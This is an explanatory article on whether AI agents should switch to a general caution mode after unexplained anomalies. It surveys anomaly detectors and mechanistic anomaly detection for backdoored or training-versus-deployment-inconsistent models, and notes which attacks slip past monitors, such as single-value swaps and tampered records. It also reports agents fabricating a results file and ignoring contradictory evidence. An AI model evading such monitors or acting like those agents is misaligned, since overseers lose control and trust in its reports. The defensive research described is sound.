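# Should AI agents become generally cautious when they meet an unexplained anomaly?

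## What a diffuse caution mode is and why one might want it

A diffuse caution mode is a safety design for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task, call software tools and act on the results with little supervision. When something looks wrong and nobody yet knows why, the agent switches to working more conservatively, with fewer permissions and more human checks. The mode is called "diffuse" because it responds to a general sign of trouble rather than a specific threat. Spacecraft have long had a safe mode based on the same idea. The alternative is to identify the kind of trouble first and then apply the remedy for it.

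Suppose an agent pays a company's supplier invoices. Before sending money, it checks the purchase order and the delivery log, then looks up the supplier's bank details. An invoice for €18,400 arrives from a supplier the company has used for years. The amount matches the purchase order, but the delivery log shows no delivery. The supplier register returns a bank account ending in 4471, although an hour earlier it returned one ending in 0926 for another invoice from the same supplier. No error message appears. A bug may have left two copies of the register with different data. Someone may be trying to divert the payment. The company's security staff may have planted the records as a test, or the agent may have confused two suppliers with similar names.

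The attack is a realistic possibility. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, includes a similar hypothetical scenario. An intruder takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's broad access and approves payments without setting off an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because the payments go out under the agent's identity.

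Many agents would go ahead despite an unexplained anomaly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one with a single planted reason to hold back. A pair counted only if the agent handled both tasks correctly, so an agent that always refused or always went ahead would score zero. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of planted reason, and the models got an average of 28 percent of those pairs right. On tasks where the reason emerged only during the work, 74 percent of failures came after the agent had received the tool result that should have stopped it. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

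In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the researchers report no human check of its reliability. They studied only failed runs, so their results don't show how often such contradictions appear in successful ones, which anyone building an alarm would need to know.

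### The four parts of the design

A caution mode needs a signal, a threshold, a set of cautious behaviours and an exit.

The signal is a measurement showing that inputs, behaviour or internal computation differ from a trusted reference, but not why. For the invoice agent, it could be the number of conflicts between the company's records, which is two this morning. Other signals come from the agent's behaviour, such as a sudden run of large payments, or from the model's internal computation, as in mechanistic anomaly detection. Many detectors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data developers used to train or test the system. But how unusual an input is is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A first invoice in Icelandic krónur is out of distribution and probably harmless, while a forgery copied from last month's genuine invoice may look ordinary.

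The threshold is the level at which the signal becomes an alarm. Wherever the company sets it, the detector can still raise an alarm with no real threat behind it (a false alarm) or fail to raise one for a real threat (a miss). Lowering a given detector's threshold generally means fewer misses and more false alarms. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen anomalous case above a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC covers all thresholds, so the company cannot work out from it alone how many of its alarms will be false at the threshold it picks. That depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which a real threat is present. If ten invoices in 10,000 involve a real threat, the base rate is 0.1 percent, and even a good detector may produce mostly false alarms. Choosing a threshold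 therefore requires a proper cost calculation.

Once the alarm goes off, the cautious agent keeps reading records and drafting payments, but it sends none and passes the conflicting entries to a clerk. The payment matters most because it is an irreversible action, and the company may never get the money back. Without permission to pay, the agent may stay wrong about a supplier all morning without costing the company €18,400. Telling it to think again may not give the same protection. In 34 of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, some response followed the trouble, usually a new plan or a retry, but none fully removed the faulty belief or other corrupted state. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief.

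The exit is the rule for returning to normal operation, in which the agent has its full permissions. The clerk might ring the supplier on the number in the original contract, confirm that 0926 is the right account and release the payments. The clerk can do this without a full diagnosis, and may never learn why the register returned 4471.

### The same invoice with a threat-specific response

To give a threat-specific response, an agent must first work out which known kind of anomaly it has met. Each of the four possible causes calls for a different response, and a wrong diagnosis causes problems of its own.

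| Diagnosis | Tailored remedy | If the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the register | Query again, pay once the copies agree | Both copies may by then hold a thief's account number |
| Attack | Revoke credentials, freeze the supplier's record, call the security team | An honest supplier goes unpaid and staff lose access |
| Planned test | Report it and follow the test plan | A real intruder passes for a drill |
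| Agent's own error | Discard its conclusions and start again from the invoice | The agent reads the same forged record twice |

Some developers already build agents along these lines. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates apps through their screens, sorts more than fifty causes of abnormal states into fourteen labels, each with its own expected behaviour. If a session has expired, the agent stops and asks the user to log in. If a step needs a person to do it, the agent pauses and then resumes where possible. All fourteen labels lead to stopping, pausing or handing back control, so the diagnosis mainly determines what the agent tells the user and whether it can resume. *Agent System Operations* (2026) also puts finding the root cause before recovery, but it adds preventive checks before actions that are costly, unsafe or irreversible.

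While a conflict in the records remains unexplained, an agent in the caution mode can't make payments, whereas the threat-specific design changes nothing until the classifier identifies the cause. If the cause isn't on the classifier's list, that may never happen. A company could combine the two designs by using the caution mode while the classifier looks for the cause.

### The case for acting before the diagnosis

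Lists of known failures can miss many of the failures an agent meets. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) built a software layer that reads failed tool calls, sorts them by kind and adds a sentence of guidance for the agent. They wrote the sorting rules from the error messages of common programming languages, libraries and protocols, then froze them. They tested the rules on ToolMaze, a benchmark of planted tool failures whose wording they had not seen. The rules gave the right guidance for 29.8 percent of explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9 percent and none for the rest. Such rules would have nothing to match in the case of the conflicting bank accounts, which come with no error message.

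Some harms are on no list because nobody imagined them. In an August notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. A list of attacks would not have included this case because there was no attacker. A general alarm can help with unlisted threats, but only when they change what it measures, and an agent taking a shortcut may not change it. In the invoice example, if a thief had changed the register a week earlier, both lookups that morning would have returned the same account, leaving no discrepancy to detect.

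Speed is the other reason. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the price of the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, fell by 12.75 points in roughly half a second, according to the Senate testimony of Duffy (2010), chairman of the company that ran the exchange. No investigation could have finished in that time, but an automatic control paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and it needed no explanation of who was selling or why. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, summarising the official findings, reports that selling pressure then eased somewhat, buyers came back and prices stabilised. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates those findings to 30 September, nearly five months after the pause. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with leading to the rally that followed, but it had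 an obvious interest in that reading, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause.

Emergency medical dispatch uses a milder version of this idea. In the system the IAED Journal describes, dispatchers repeat their question when a caller reports "a heart attack", because all but two of the protocols start from signs, symptoms or events rather than a diagnosis. Different symptoms lead to different protocols, so the system doesn't use a single mode for everything. But it shows that people can choose a response based on what they observe before they know the cause.

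### The case for diagnosing first

Failures that reach the agent in much the same way can require different responses. In Woo and colleagues' examples, the agent should retry when a service is briefly unavailable, correct an empty field, and stop and tell the user when it is refused for lack of permission. On ToolMaze, software that was told the exact kind of each planted fault beat their own layer, which had to infer it from the error text, by 16.8 points with smaller models and 18.5 with larger ones. The experimenters supplied that information, but in real use someone has to work it out. Even inferred guidance helped in a small trial with a coding agent, though. When a data service refused access, the agent with the layer reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the layer, it reported the problem in 67 percent of runs with one model and 50 percent with another, and in the rest it wrote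 a results file that it must have made up.

The wrong remedy can cause further damage. Retrying suits a failed lookup, but Woo and colleagues warn that repeating a payment that has already gone through may pay the supplier twice. *SecODD* (2026) describes a larger hypothetical case. After maintenance, a company's clocks drift, and one-time login codes, which depend on the clock, begin to fail in bulk. A security agent mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the whole organisation, locking out legitimate users. The case shows why an agent needs to distinguish causes that look alike, but the proposed fix is close to a caution mode. While the clocks are in doubt, the agent cannot revoke credentials across the organisation and instead uses limited measures, such as slowing logins or asking for extra proof of identity.

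In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) argue that an incomplete tool result often calls for a retry, whereas a contradictory one calls for a check against an independent source. This distinction applies directly to the invoice. They also argue that the wrong response can be as harmful as none, but their experiment measured warning signals rather than the effect of remedies, so it did not test this claim. It did suggest that an agent could recognise some kinds of failure on arrival. In retail customer-service tasks, they replaced a customer's payment code with a valid-looking one that was not the customer's, and a measure of how well the result fitted the earlier conversation shifted in the expected direction in 30 of 37 cases. When they falsified an order status, it did so in only 26 of 46 cases, little better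 than chance.

Stopping all payments for every odd record would also be disruptive, because suppliers would have to wait and clerks would spend their mornings on the phone. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a graded alternative. Operators might only record an isolated minor anomaly, make changes if it persists or other evidence supports it, and intervene at once if credible evidence points to something severe. This does not require a full diagnosis, but it does require judging severity, which is hard for the invoice. The mismatched account number could simply mean that the register is slow to update, or it could lead to a loss of €18,400.

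### A recommendation that still needs a test

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents that covers research and industry documents from 2023 to 2025, clearly favors general caution. It recommends "risk-adaptive quarantine", in which the operator lowers the agent's autonomy after any anomaly or policy violation. The operator pauses the agent's actions, switches it to dry runs that simulate each step without carrying it out, and requires a person to approve what it does. The operator also revokes the agent's short-lived credentials and restricts its outgoing network traffic, while keeping the session intact for investigators. Payments need human approval even outside quarantine. For the invoice agent, these measures would be almost the same as the caution mode, with credential revocation added.

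Others propose similar mechanisms. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a circuit breaker for agents that manage computing clusters. It hands an incident to a human after repeated failed repairs or repeated refusals by the access policy, whatever the cause. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies to monitor agents for anomalies so that they can switch to a fallback in time, and to be able to halt an agent quickly and restore the last known safe state.

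The survey recommends the quarantine but does not test it experimentally. Its appendix does not report how often such a quarantine would have stopped an attack or how often a slow database would have triggered one. Dehghantanha calls for more empirical testing of the proposed controls in real deployments and defines eight measures that a test could use, including the share of scenarios in which an agent breaks policy and the time from the start of an incident to its containment. None of them counts the legitimate work that a quarantine delays.

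## Detecting anomalies in what the agent sees and does

A company that wants its agent to slow down after any anomaly first needs a way to detect anomalies. The simplest detectors compare the agent's inputs, tool results and actions with those from runs the company trusts. Unlike detectors that read a model's internal computation, they don't need access to the model, which helps when it belongs to another firm.

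The best evidence that such alarms improve results comes from robotics. Researchers have also tested detectors on language-model agents, but mostly by checking whether a detector can pick out the bad runs from a set of recorded ones. Those tests don't show whether the agent would have done better if an alarm had interrupted it.

### Building a detector from trusted runs

The company first collects runs it has good reason to trust, such as last quarter's invoices that clerks checked by hand. If these runs include a theft that nobody noticed, the detector will treat similar thefts as normal.

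Each run then has to become a list of numbers. These can be simple counts, such as how many tools the agent called. They can also be an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text or image so that similar content gets similar numbers. The detector scores a new run by its distance from the most similar trusted run:

$$s(x) = \min_{z \in Z} d(f(x), z)$$

Here f(x) is the list of numbers for the new run x, Z is the set of lists for the trusted runs, and d is usually the straight-line distance. The detector raises an alarm when s(x) is above a cut-off.

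To set the cut-off, the company scores other normal runs that it kept out of Z, because a run in Z would have a distance of zero from itself. If 95 percent of these held-out runs score below the cut-off, about 5 percent of future normal runs will raise a false alarm, as long as future runs resemble past ones.

Each run of the invoice agent can be reduced to two numbers, the tool calls it made and the conflicts it found between records. Four trusted runs have the values (6, 0), (7, 0), (8, 0) and (9, 0). Four held-out normal runs have (6, 0), (7, 0), (10, 0) and (8, 1), so their distances from the nearest trusted run are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The company sets the cut-off at 1. This morning's invoice took eight tool calls and produced two conflicts. The nearest trusted run is (8, 0), at a distance of 2, which exceeds the cut-off and sets off the alarm. The calculation arbitrarily treats one extra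 tool call as equal to one extra conflict. In practice, engineers rescale the numbers, and the scaling can determine which runs raise alarms.

Another approach is to train several models on the trusted data, each from a different random start or on a different sample, and measure how much they disagree about a new case. If M models each estimate the probability that a clerk would approve a payment, their disagreement is the variance of the estimates:

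$$D(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(p_m(x) - \bar{p}(x)\right)^2$$

where p̄(x) is their average. For a routine invoice, three models might answer 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, with a variance of about 0.00007. For an unusual one they might answer 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with a variance of about 0.107. The idea is that models trained on the same data agree where the data taught them what to do and diverge where it didn't. But they can also share a mistake. If all three answer 0.97 for a forged invoice, the variance is zero.

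*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews many such methods, mainly for robots and vehicles. Most of the methods that an outside detector might use belong to one of five families.

| Family | What counts as unfamiliar | A common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | A case far from every trusted case | Often works poorly with very long lists of numbers |
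| Density | A case in a region where trusted cases are rare | May assume a shape for the data that is wrong |
| Reconstruction | A case that a network trained to compress and rebuild normal cases rebuilds badly | Less accurate near the edge of what is normal |
| Ensemble | A case on which several models disagree | The models may share the same error |
| Drift test | A batch of recent cases that differs from older ones | Needs many cases before it can react |

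Hodge and colleagues consider common ensemble methods good enough for checking a system before release, but not for most safety-critical monitoring during operation.

### Inputs and tool results

*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of the distance method on a working machine. A robot arm reached for a door handle while its wrist camera collected 3,700 images of normal operation. A neural network turned each image into 2,048 numbers. During a task, the detector measured the distance between the current image and its nearest neighbour in the collection, and raised an alarm if it exceeded 29.7. The researchers chose that cut-off because it worked best on 692 labelled images, a fifth of them anomalous. In the anomalous images, either a hand or an object blocked the view or the arm had strayed from its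 path.

On 467 further images, the detector caught 82.3 percent of the anomalies, and 73.8 percent of its alarms were correct. That works out to 79 of 96 anomalies caught and false alarms on 28 of 371 normal images, or 7.5 percent. The detector checks about 15 images a second, so false alarms would probably interrupt the robot often.

After an alarm, the robot paused for a few seconds. If the anomaly persisted, it moved its arm slightly, and if that failed, it restarted from a position that had worked before. These steps amount to a small caution mode because the robot can take them without knowing what went wrong. In 20 trials with planted anomalies, the robot never reached the handle without the detector and recovery steps, and it succeeded in 75 percent of trials with them. Restarting accounted for nine of the 15 successes. The researchers did not test a robot that restarted at random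 times, so some of the gain may come from having extra attempts. The result was much weaker on a second task, placing an object in a bowl, where success rose from 48 to 60 percent over 25 trials, a difference of three trials. The researchers also removed each obstacle in that task after five to eight seconds, which favours any robot that waits.

For a language-model agent, the equivalent of the camera image is the text it sends to its tools and gets back. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained detectors on 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones from a public benchmark. In the attacked sessions, someone had altered what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. The best detector used embeddings of this text and reached an AUROC of 0.975 on tasks it had not seen in training. On a second benchmark, with shorter sessions, subtler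 attacks and over 2,000 different tools, the best AUROC was 0.784.

The attack most like the invoice case was the hardest to catch. When the attacker changed only what the agent sent to a tool, such as by swapping one file path for another, one of Zavrak's detectors caught 21 of 57 sessions (37 percent). It caught 82 percent when the attacker falsified only the tool's response and 87 percent when the attacker falsified both. Replacing one value barely changes the embedding of the whole text, so a bank account ending in 4471 looks much like one ending in 0926. A detector would do better to compare the account numbers directly.

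The 0.975 may also be too high. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the normal ones came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's writing style. The detector also works only after a session has finished, which is too late to stop a payment.

### The agent's actions

A behavioural baseline describes how an agent usually works, including which tools it calls, how often and in what order. Comparing the agent's actions with this baseline can reveal problems that don't show up in any single input. If the invoice agent normally reads the purchase order before paying, a payment without that step is suspicious even when nothing looks wrong with the invoice.

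*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds such a baseline automatically. It learns the usual order of tool calls from past runs and derives rules about which calls make sense together. A new run must pass both checks. For example, an agent in a clinic might call its tools in the normal order but send a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist, which the second check should catch. The researchers tested TraceAegis on a healthcare agent and a corporate procurement agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. It had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal runs caught, and a perfect score is 1.0. The researchers built this benchmark themselves, and an agent with less regular work would be harder to profile.

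Detectors that read an agent's steps in order can do much better than simpler methods. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) first averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a run and applied three standard outlier detectors. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, whereas flagging every run would have scored about 0.63. Averaging hides anomalies because one odd step among ten barely changes the average. A network that read the steps in order and compared them with the task scored 0.92, although its performance fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of more than ten. A language model had created the anomalies by inserting out-of-place steps, such as closing a music app halfway through a request for song charts, and real anomalies may be less obvious. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models do poorly at telling anomalous runs from normal ones, and that a detector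 trained on deliberately corrupted runs does better.

Many attacks leave the pattern of tool use unchanged. When Zavrak removed the text and kept only the tool names, the length of each response and a numerical code for what the agent sent, AUROC fell to 0.64. AUROC was 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, because the detector could learn which tools went with which task. A company that tests a detector on familiar tasks may greatly overestimate how well it works on new ones.

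In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) give the most direct comparison of what different signals miss. They trained reconstruction detectors only on normal runs, more than 2,000 for each of several multi-agent applications, and chose the cut-offs using a smaller labelled set. One detector used measurements such as running time, tool counts and the amount of text processed, while the other used embeddings of what the agents wrote.

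When a malicious website made agents follow one link after another, the detector based on running time and counts flagged 97 percent of attacked runs and 9 percent of normal ones. When an attacker instead planted false information in the agents' database, the same detector was nearly useless, flagging 80 percent of attacked runs and 75 percent of normal ones. The text detector flagged 71 percent of attacked runs and 28 percent of normal ones. Combining the two signals helped in some cases but did worse than chance on the database attack. Averaged over all five kinds of failure, the combined detector caught 77 percent of bad runs and raised false alarms on 27 percent of normal ones. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and newer agents may produce different patterns.

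### Slow drift across sessions

Some changes are too gradual to show up in any single session. After a model update, an invoice agent might check delivery logs a little less often each week, while every session still looks normal. The company has to compare batches of sessions to notice this.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose tracking the mix of tool calls and the mix of outcomes over a sliding window. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they separate:

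$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

P(a) is the recent share of action a, and Q(a) is its share in the trusted period. Suppose the invoice agent used to spend 70 percent of its calls reading records, 20 percent drafting payments and 10 percent sending them. If the shares are now 50, 20 and 30 percent, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.16. As with the distance score, the company needs normal data to learn how much this number varies by chance. Measuring recent shares over a shorter window reveals changes sooner, but the divergence then varies more by chance.

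A mix of actions doesn't show their order or destination. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of five consecutive transfers of $4,800 to the same account. Each one is ordinary, but together they may be an attempt to stay under a reporting limit. Their design uses a separate component to search the history for known suspicious sequences, so it can catch only patterns that somebody thought of beforehand. They have written the software but not yet measured how well it works.

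Legitimate changes cause drift too. Solomon and colleagues found that replacing one of an agent's tools made retraining necessary, while rewording a task without changing its meaning usually did not. If the company never updates its collection of trusted runs, alarms will multiply as the business changes, but if it adds recent runs automatically, a slow decline in the agent's behaviour will come to count as normal. Having a clerk review runs before they are added would help but would take more work.

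### When the setting changes

A cut-off that worked last month may not work in new conditions, even if the detector stays the same. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in robots that follow written instructions. Its detector reads the robot model's internal state to predict whether a task will fail, so it isn't purely an outside one. But its cut-off is set in the usual way, from earlier runs. At each moment in a task, the cut-off is the average predicted risk at that moment in past successful runs, plus a margin.

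The researchers added runs with deliberate changes, such as extra objects on the table or a reworded instruction, to those used to train the detector and set its cut-off. They then tested it under harder conditions, including new objects, clutter and different lighting. Average F1 across nine settings of the alarm's sensitivity rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one robot model and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another.

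Preparing for change clearly helped, but the first result is still poor. Well over half of that robot's test runs failed, so a detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report gains on their version of AUROC, which scores constant guessing at 0 rather than 0.5, so the figures aren't comparable with other studies. They warn that performance may still drop when the robot meets a kind of change that the added runs didn't include.

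Natural changes can be hard to detect. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) tested detection methods on driving data that included cities and weather absent from training. Earlier methods scored at most 56.8 percent on AUROC, where guessing scores 50 percent, and versions built on ensembles of five models scored 50.9 and 52.1 percent. The paper's own method scored 71.0 percent. It has a network predict the second half of a vehicle's recent path from the first half, then measures how much the network would have to change to correct its error.

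### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Even a perfect novelty detector would make mistakes about danger. In the earlier example, this morning's suspicious invoice had a distance of 2. A legitimate invoice with so many items that the agent needs 15 tool calls would have no conflicts but a distance of 6, so it would look three times as anomalous. If a thief had changed the supplier register a week earlier, the agent would make eight calls and find no conflicts, and the fraudulent invoice would have a distance of 0.

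Santhanam and colleagues saw both errors in their robot study. The detector raised false alarms when the arm's own motion blurred the image, and it missed a collision with the door handle because the view looked normal. Missed collisions caused most of the remaining failures in the door-handle trials. The researchers suggest adding force or sound measurements, since a force sensor may easily detect a collision that doesn't show up on a wrist camera.

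Hodge and colleagues criticise work that treats "in distribution" as safe and "out of distribution" as unsafe. A system can handle a new situation safely, and a model can fail in a familiar one because it never learned that part of its job properly. They still see a reason for caution in new situations, because the evidence that a system is safe applies only to the conditions its developers tested, and nobody can guarantee safety outside them. On this view, an alarm means the company has lost its grounds for trusting the agent, which justifies a temporary limit on payments but not an accusation of fraud.

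The choice of what to measure can narrow the gap. In Zavrak's experiments, giving the same kind of network the text of the tool calls raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.92, while switching between four kinds of network changed it by less than 0.03. For the invoice agent, counting conflicts between records is more useful than counting tool calls because a conflict is plausibly connected to a wrong payment. Choosing such signals requires some idea of what could go wrong, but not a list of specific attacks.

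Training on labelled attacks narrows it further, and Zavrak got the strongest results this way. But a detector trained this way learns what known attacks look like, and it may miss the unlisted threats that make a general alarm attractive. A detector trained only on normal runs doesn't depend on known attacks, but it tends to raise more false alarms.

A company can also judge the danger after the general alarm goes off. Solomon and colleagues gave flagged runs to a language model that could label them harmless or assign them to a known type of failure. This cut false alarms by about 60 percent on average. The model often mistook attacks for ordinary made-up answers, so its diagnosis would be a poor basis for choosing a remedy. If it labels a real attack harmless, the agent resumes normal operation with the threat still there.

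## Detecting anomalies inside the model

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags cases in which a model produces its output by a different internal process than it did on trusted examples. Suppose the invoice agent approves one payment because the purchase order, delivery log and bank account all agree, and another because the supplier's reference line contains a phrase that somebody secretly trained the model to obey. The tool calls are the same, so a detector that compares runs may miss the difference, which lies in the model's computation.

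Detecting anomalies inside the model won't help when someone has fooled an agent that is working properly. In the case of the thief who changed the register a week earlier, the agent reaches the wrong answer by its normal process. And a company that rents its model would have to ask the provider to run the detector.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, proposed the idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that is very good at predicting what the cameras will show. Sometimes the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes because a robber will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The owner wants to tell these cases apart but can't do so from the predicted pictures,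 which are the same.

Christiano's answer starts from a set of cases in which the diamond appears safe and is safe. Something in the model's weights must account for its predictions in those cases. If the model simulates physics, this explanation, called the "normal reason", might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two video frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the explanation about stable atoms no longer applies.

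In the general version, f(x) is a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly the invoice agent favours paying. On trusted examples, f(x) varies around an average, E[f]. For a new input x*, the detector asks how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the reasons that explain the variation among trusted examples. Suppose the agent's average score for paying is 0.60, and a new invoice scores 0.95. If the usual reasons, such as matching records and a long-standing supplier, account for 0.05 of the extra 0.35, most of the agent's enthusiasm has some other source. These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet do this calculation for a large model.

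An input can be strange without the model processing it in an unusual way, and vice versa. The agent may check its first invoice in krónur the same way it checks the others, while an ordinary-looking invoice with a hidden trigger phrase may set off a process that the agent never used on trusted invoices.

A real model probably has many reasons for the same behaviour, and some bad ones may already be at work in the trusted data. Christiano suggests a cautious rule for this. Suppose reason k produces the behaviour with probability p_k, and the developer is confident that bad reasons make up at most a small share ε of the total. Any set of reasons S that covers at least 1 − ε of the total might then be the complete set of good ones. The detector looks for the set that explains the new case worst:

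$$g(x^*) = \min_{S:\ \sum_{k \in S} p_k \,\ge\, (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k p_k} r_S(x^*)$$

where r_S(x*) is the share of the new output that S explains. Say that matching records account for 90 percent of the invoice agent's approvals, standing instructions from a clerk for 9.5 percent, and some unidentified process for 0.5 percent. With ε at 1 percent, the first two reasons are enough to count as a full set. If a new approval comes entirely from the unidentified process, they explain none of it, and the detector raises an alarm. The process might turn out to be a legitimate rule for rare tax refunds. Christiano accepts some false alarms of this kind and considers them manageable.

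The larger hope was to catch a model that behaves well in training because it has to, then behaves differently in use. The same parts of the network may produce the behaviour in both periods, but for different reasons. An alarm would let the developer stop the model and retrain it on that case.

Christiano acknowledged in a 2022 post that ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation". He suggested backdoors as a simpler test. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone trains a model to give when it encounters a particular trigger. Researchers who plant a backdoor know which process produced each output, so they can check whether a detector's alarms are correct.

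### Measuring distance between activations

Most practical detectors skip the explanation. They record the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer of the network computes while it processes an input. The developer runs the model on trusted examples, records the activations h(x) at some layer, and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. The score for a new case is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

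$$M(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu)}$$

Including the covariance allows the Mahalanobis distance to detect unusual combinations of activations. For example, two activations might each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Suppose both are 2 above their means in one new case, while in another the first is 2 above and the second 2 below. The straight-line distance from the mean is about 2.8 in both cases, but the Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1 in the first and 8.9 in the second, because the second case breaks the usual pattern.

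This is a rough substitute for what Christiano had in mind. The distance shows that the internal state is unusual, but not why the model chose its output. An unfamiliar topic could move the activations just as a hidden trigger could.

### Models that answer by two different rules

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this method and many variations on it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. In the original datasets, "Alice" marked every correct case and "Bob" every faulty one, so a detector could do well just by noticing that Alice was missing. The researchers replaced the pair with 16 names for correct cases and 16 for faulty ones, and detection became harder on most tasks.

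The researchers fitted the detectors on questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, using four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other names of each kind. A detector therefore had to avoid flagging a question as anomalous just because its name was new or it was harder. The tasks included arithmetic, judging a text's sentiment, and answering questions about city populations.

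The models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. The best average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, but the detector that achieved both scores had seen the test cases as well as trusted ones, without labels for which were anomalous. This setup suits a company that collects odd cases over time to improve its detector. The results for detectors that saw only trusted cases are more relevant to a caution mode, because it has to react to the first bad case.

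| Average AUROC across tasks | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector that also saw unlabelled test cases | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Best detector that saw only trusted cases | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |

The scores behind these averages varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors reached or nearly reached 1.0 with both models. On city populations, the best result for Llama was 0.581, and on sentiment the detectors averaged 0.528. Llama had learned to use the faulty rule on both of these tasks, so the detectors had a real difference to find. On three other tasks it hadn't learned the rule properly, so the low scores there are weak evidence about the detectors. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

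One result does support Christiano's idea. Sometimes the faulty rule gives the correct answer, so its use can't be detected from the output. The best detector for Mistral still scored 0.926 on those cases, compared with 0.964 when the rule gave a wrong answer. The detector must have been responding to something other than the answer, though this may have been the type of name as much as the rule.

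Combining several detectors may not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that most methods based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some of them. Methods that estimated how each part of the network affected the answer were more independent, but they did worse overall, and simply combining them with the activation methods brought no improvement.

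Detection worked when the model's internal states for the two kinds of name were far apart, and usually failed when they were close together. But a developer can measure that distance only with examples of the anomalous behaviour, which a company guarding against unknown threats doesn't have.

EleutherAI called the results discouraging in its update on the project and gave the work a lower priority. Llama followed the faulty rule less strongly than Mistral but still clearly followed it, so a model can develop an anomaly that matters in practice and that these methods don't reliably detect. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better tests. They also wondered whether detection gets harder as models train on more text, since Llama was the more capable model, but two models are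 too few to tell.

### Checking whether trusted examples explain the output

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) came closer to Christiano's original question in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Their method measures how well trusted examples can account for what the model does on a new input, without comparing activations.

The method changes the model's weights slightly, many times over, staying close to their trained values. After each change, it measures the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives little probability to an answer. It does this for the trusted examples and for the new case. Nobody knows the correct answer to the new case, so the method uses whatever answer the unchanged model gave. If the new case depends on the same internal machinery as the trusted ones, the same changes should hurt both, and their losses should rise and fall together.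 The basic score is the average correlation:

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

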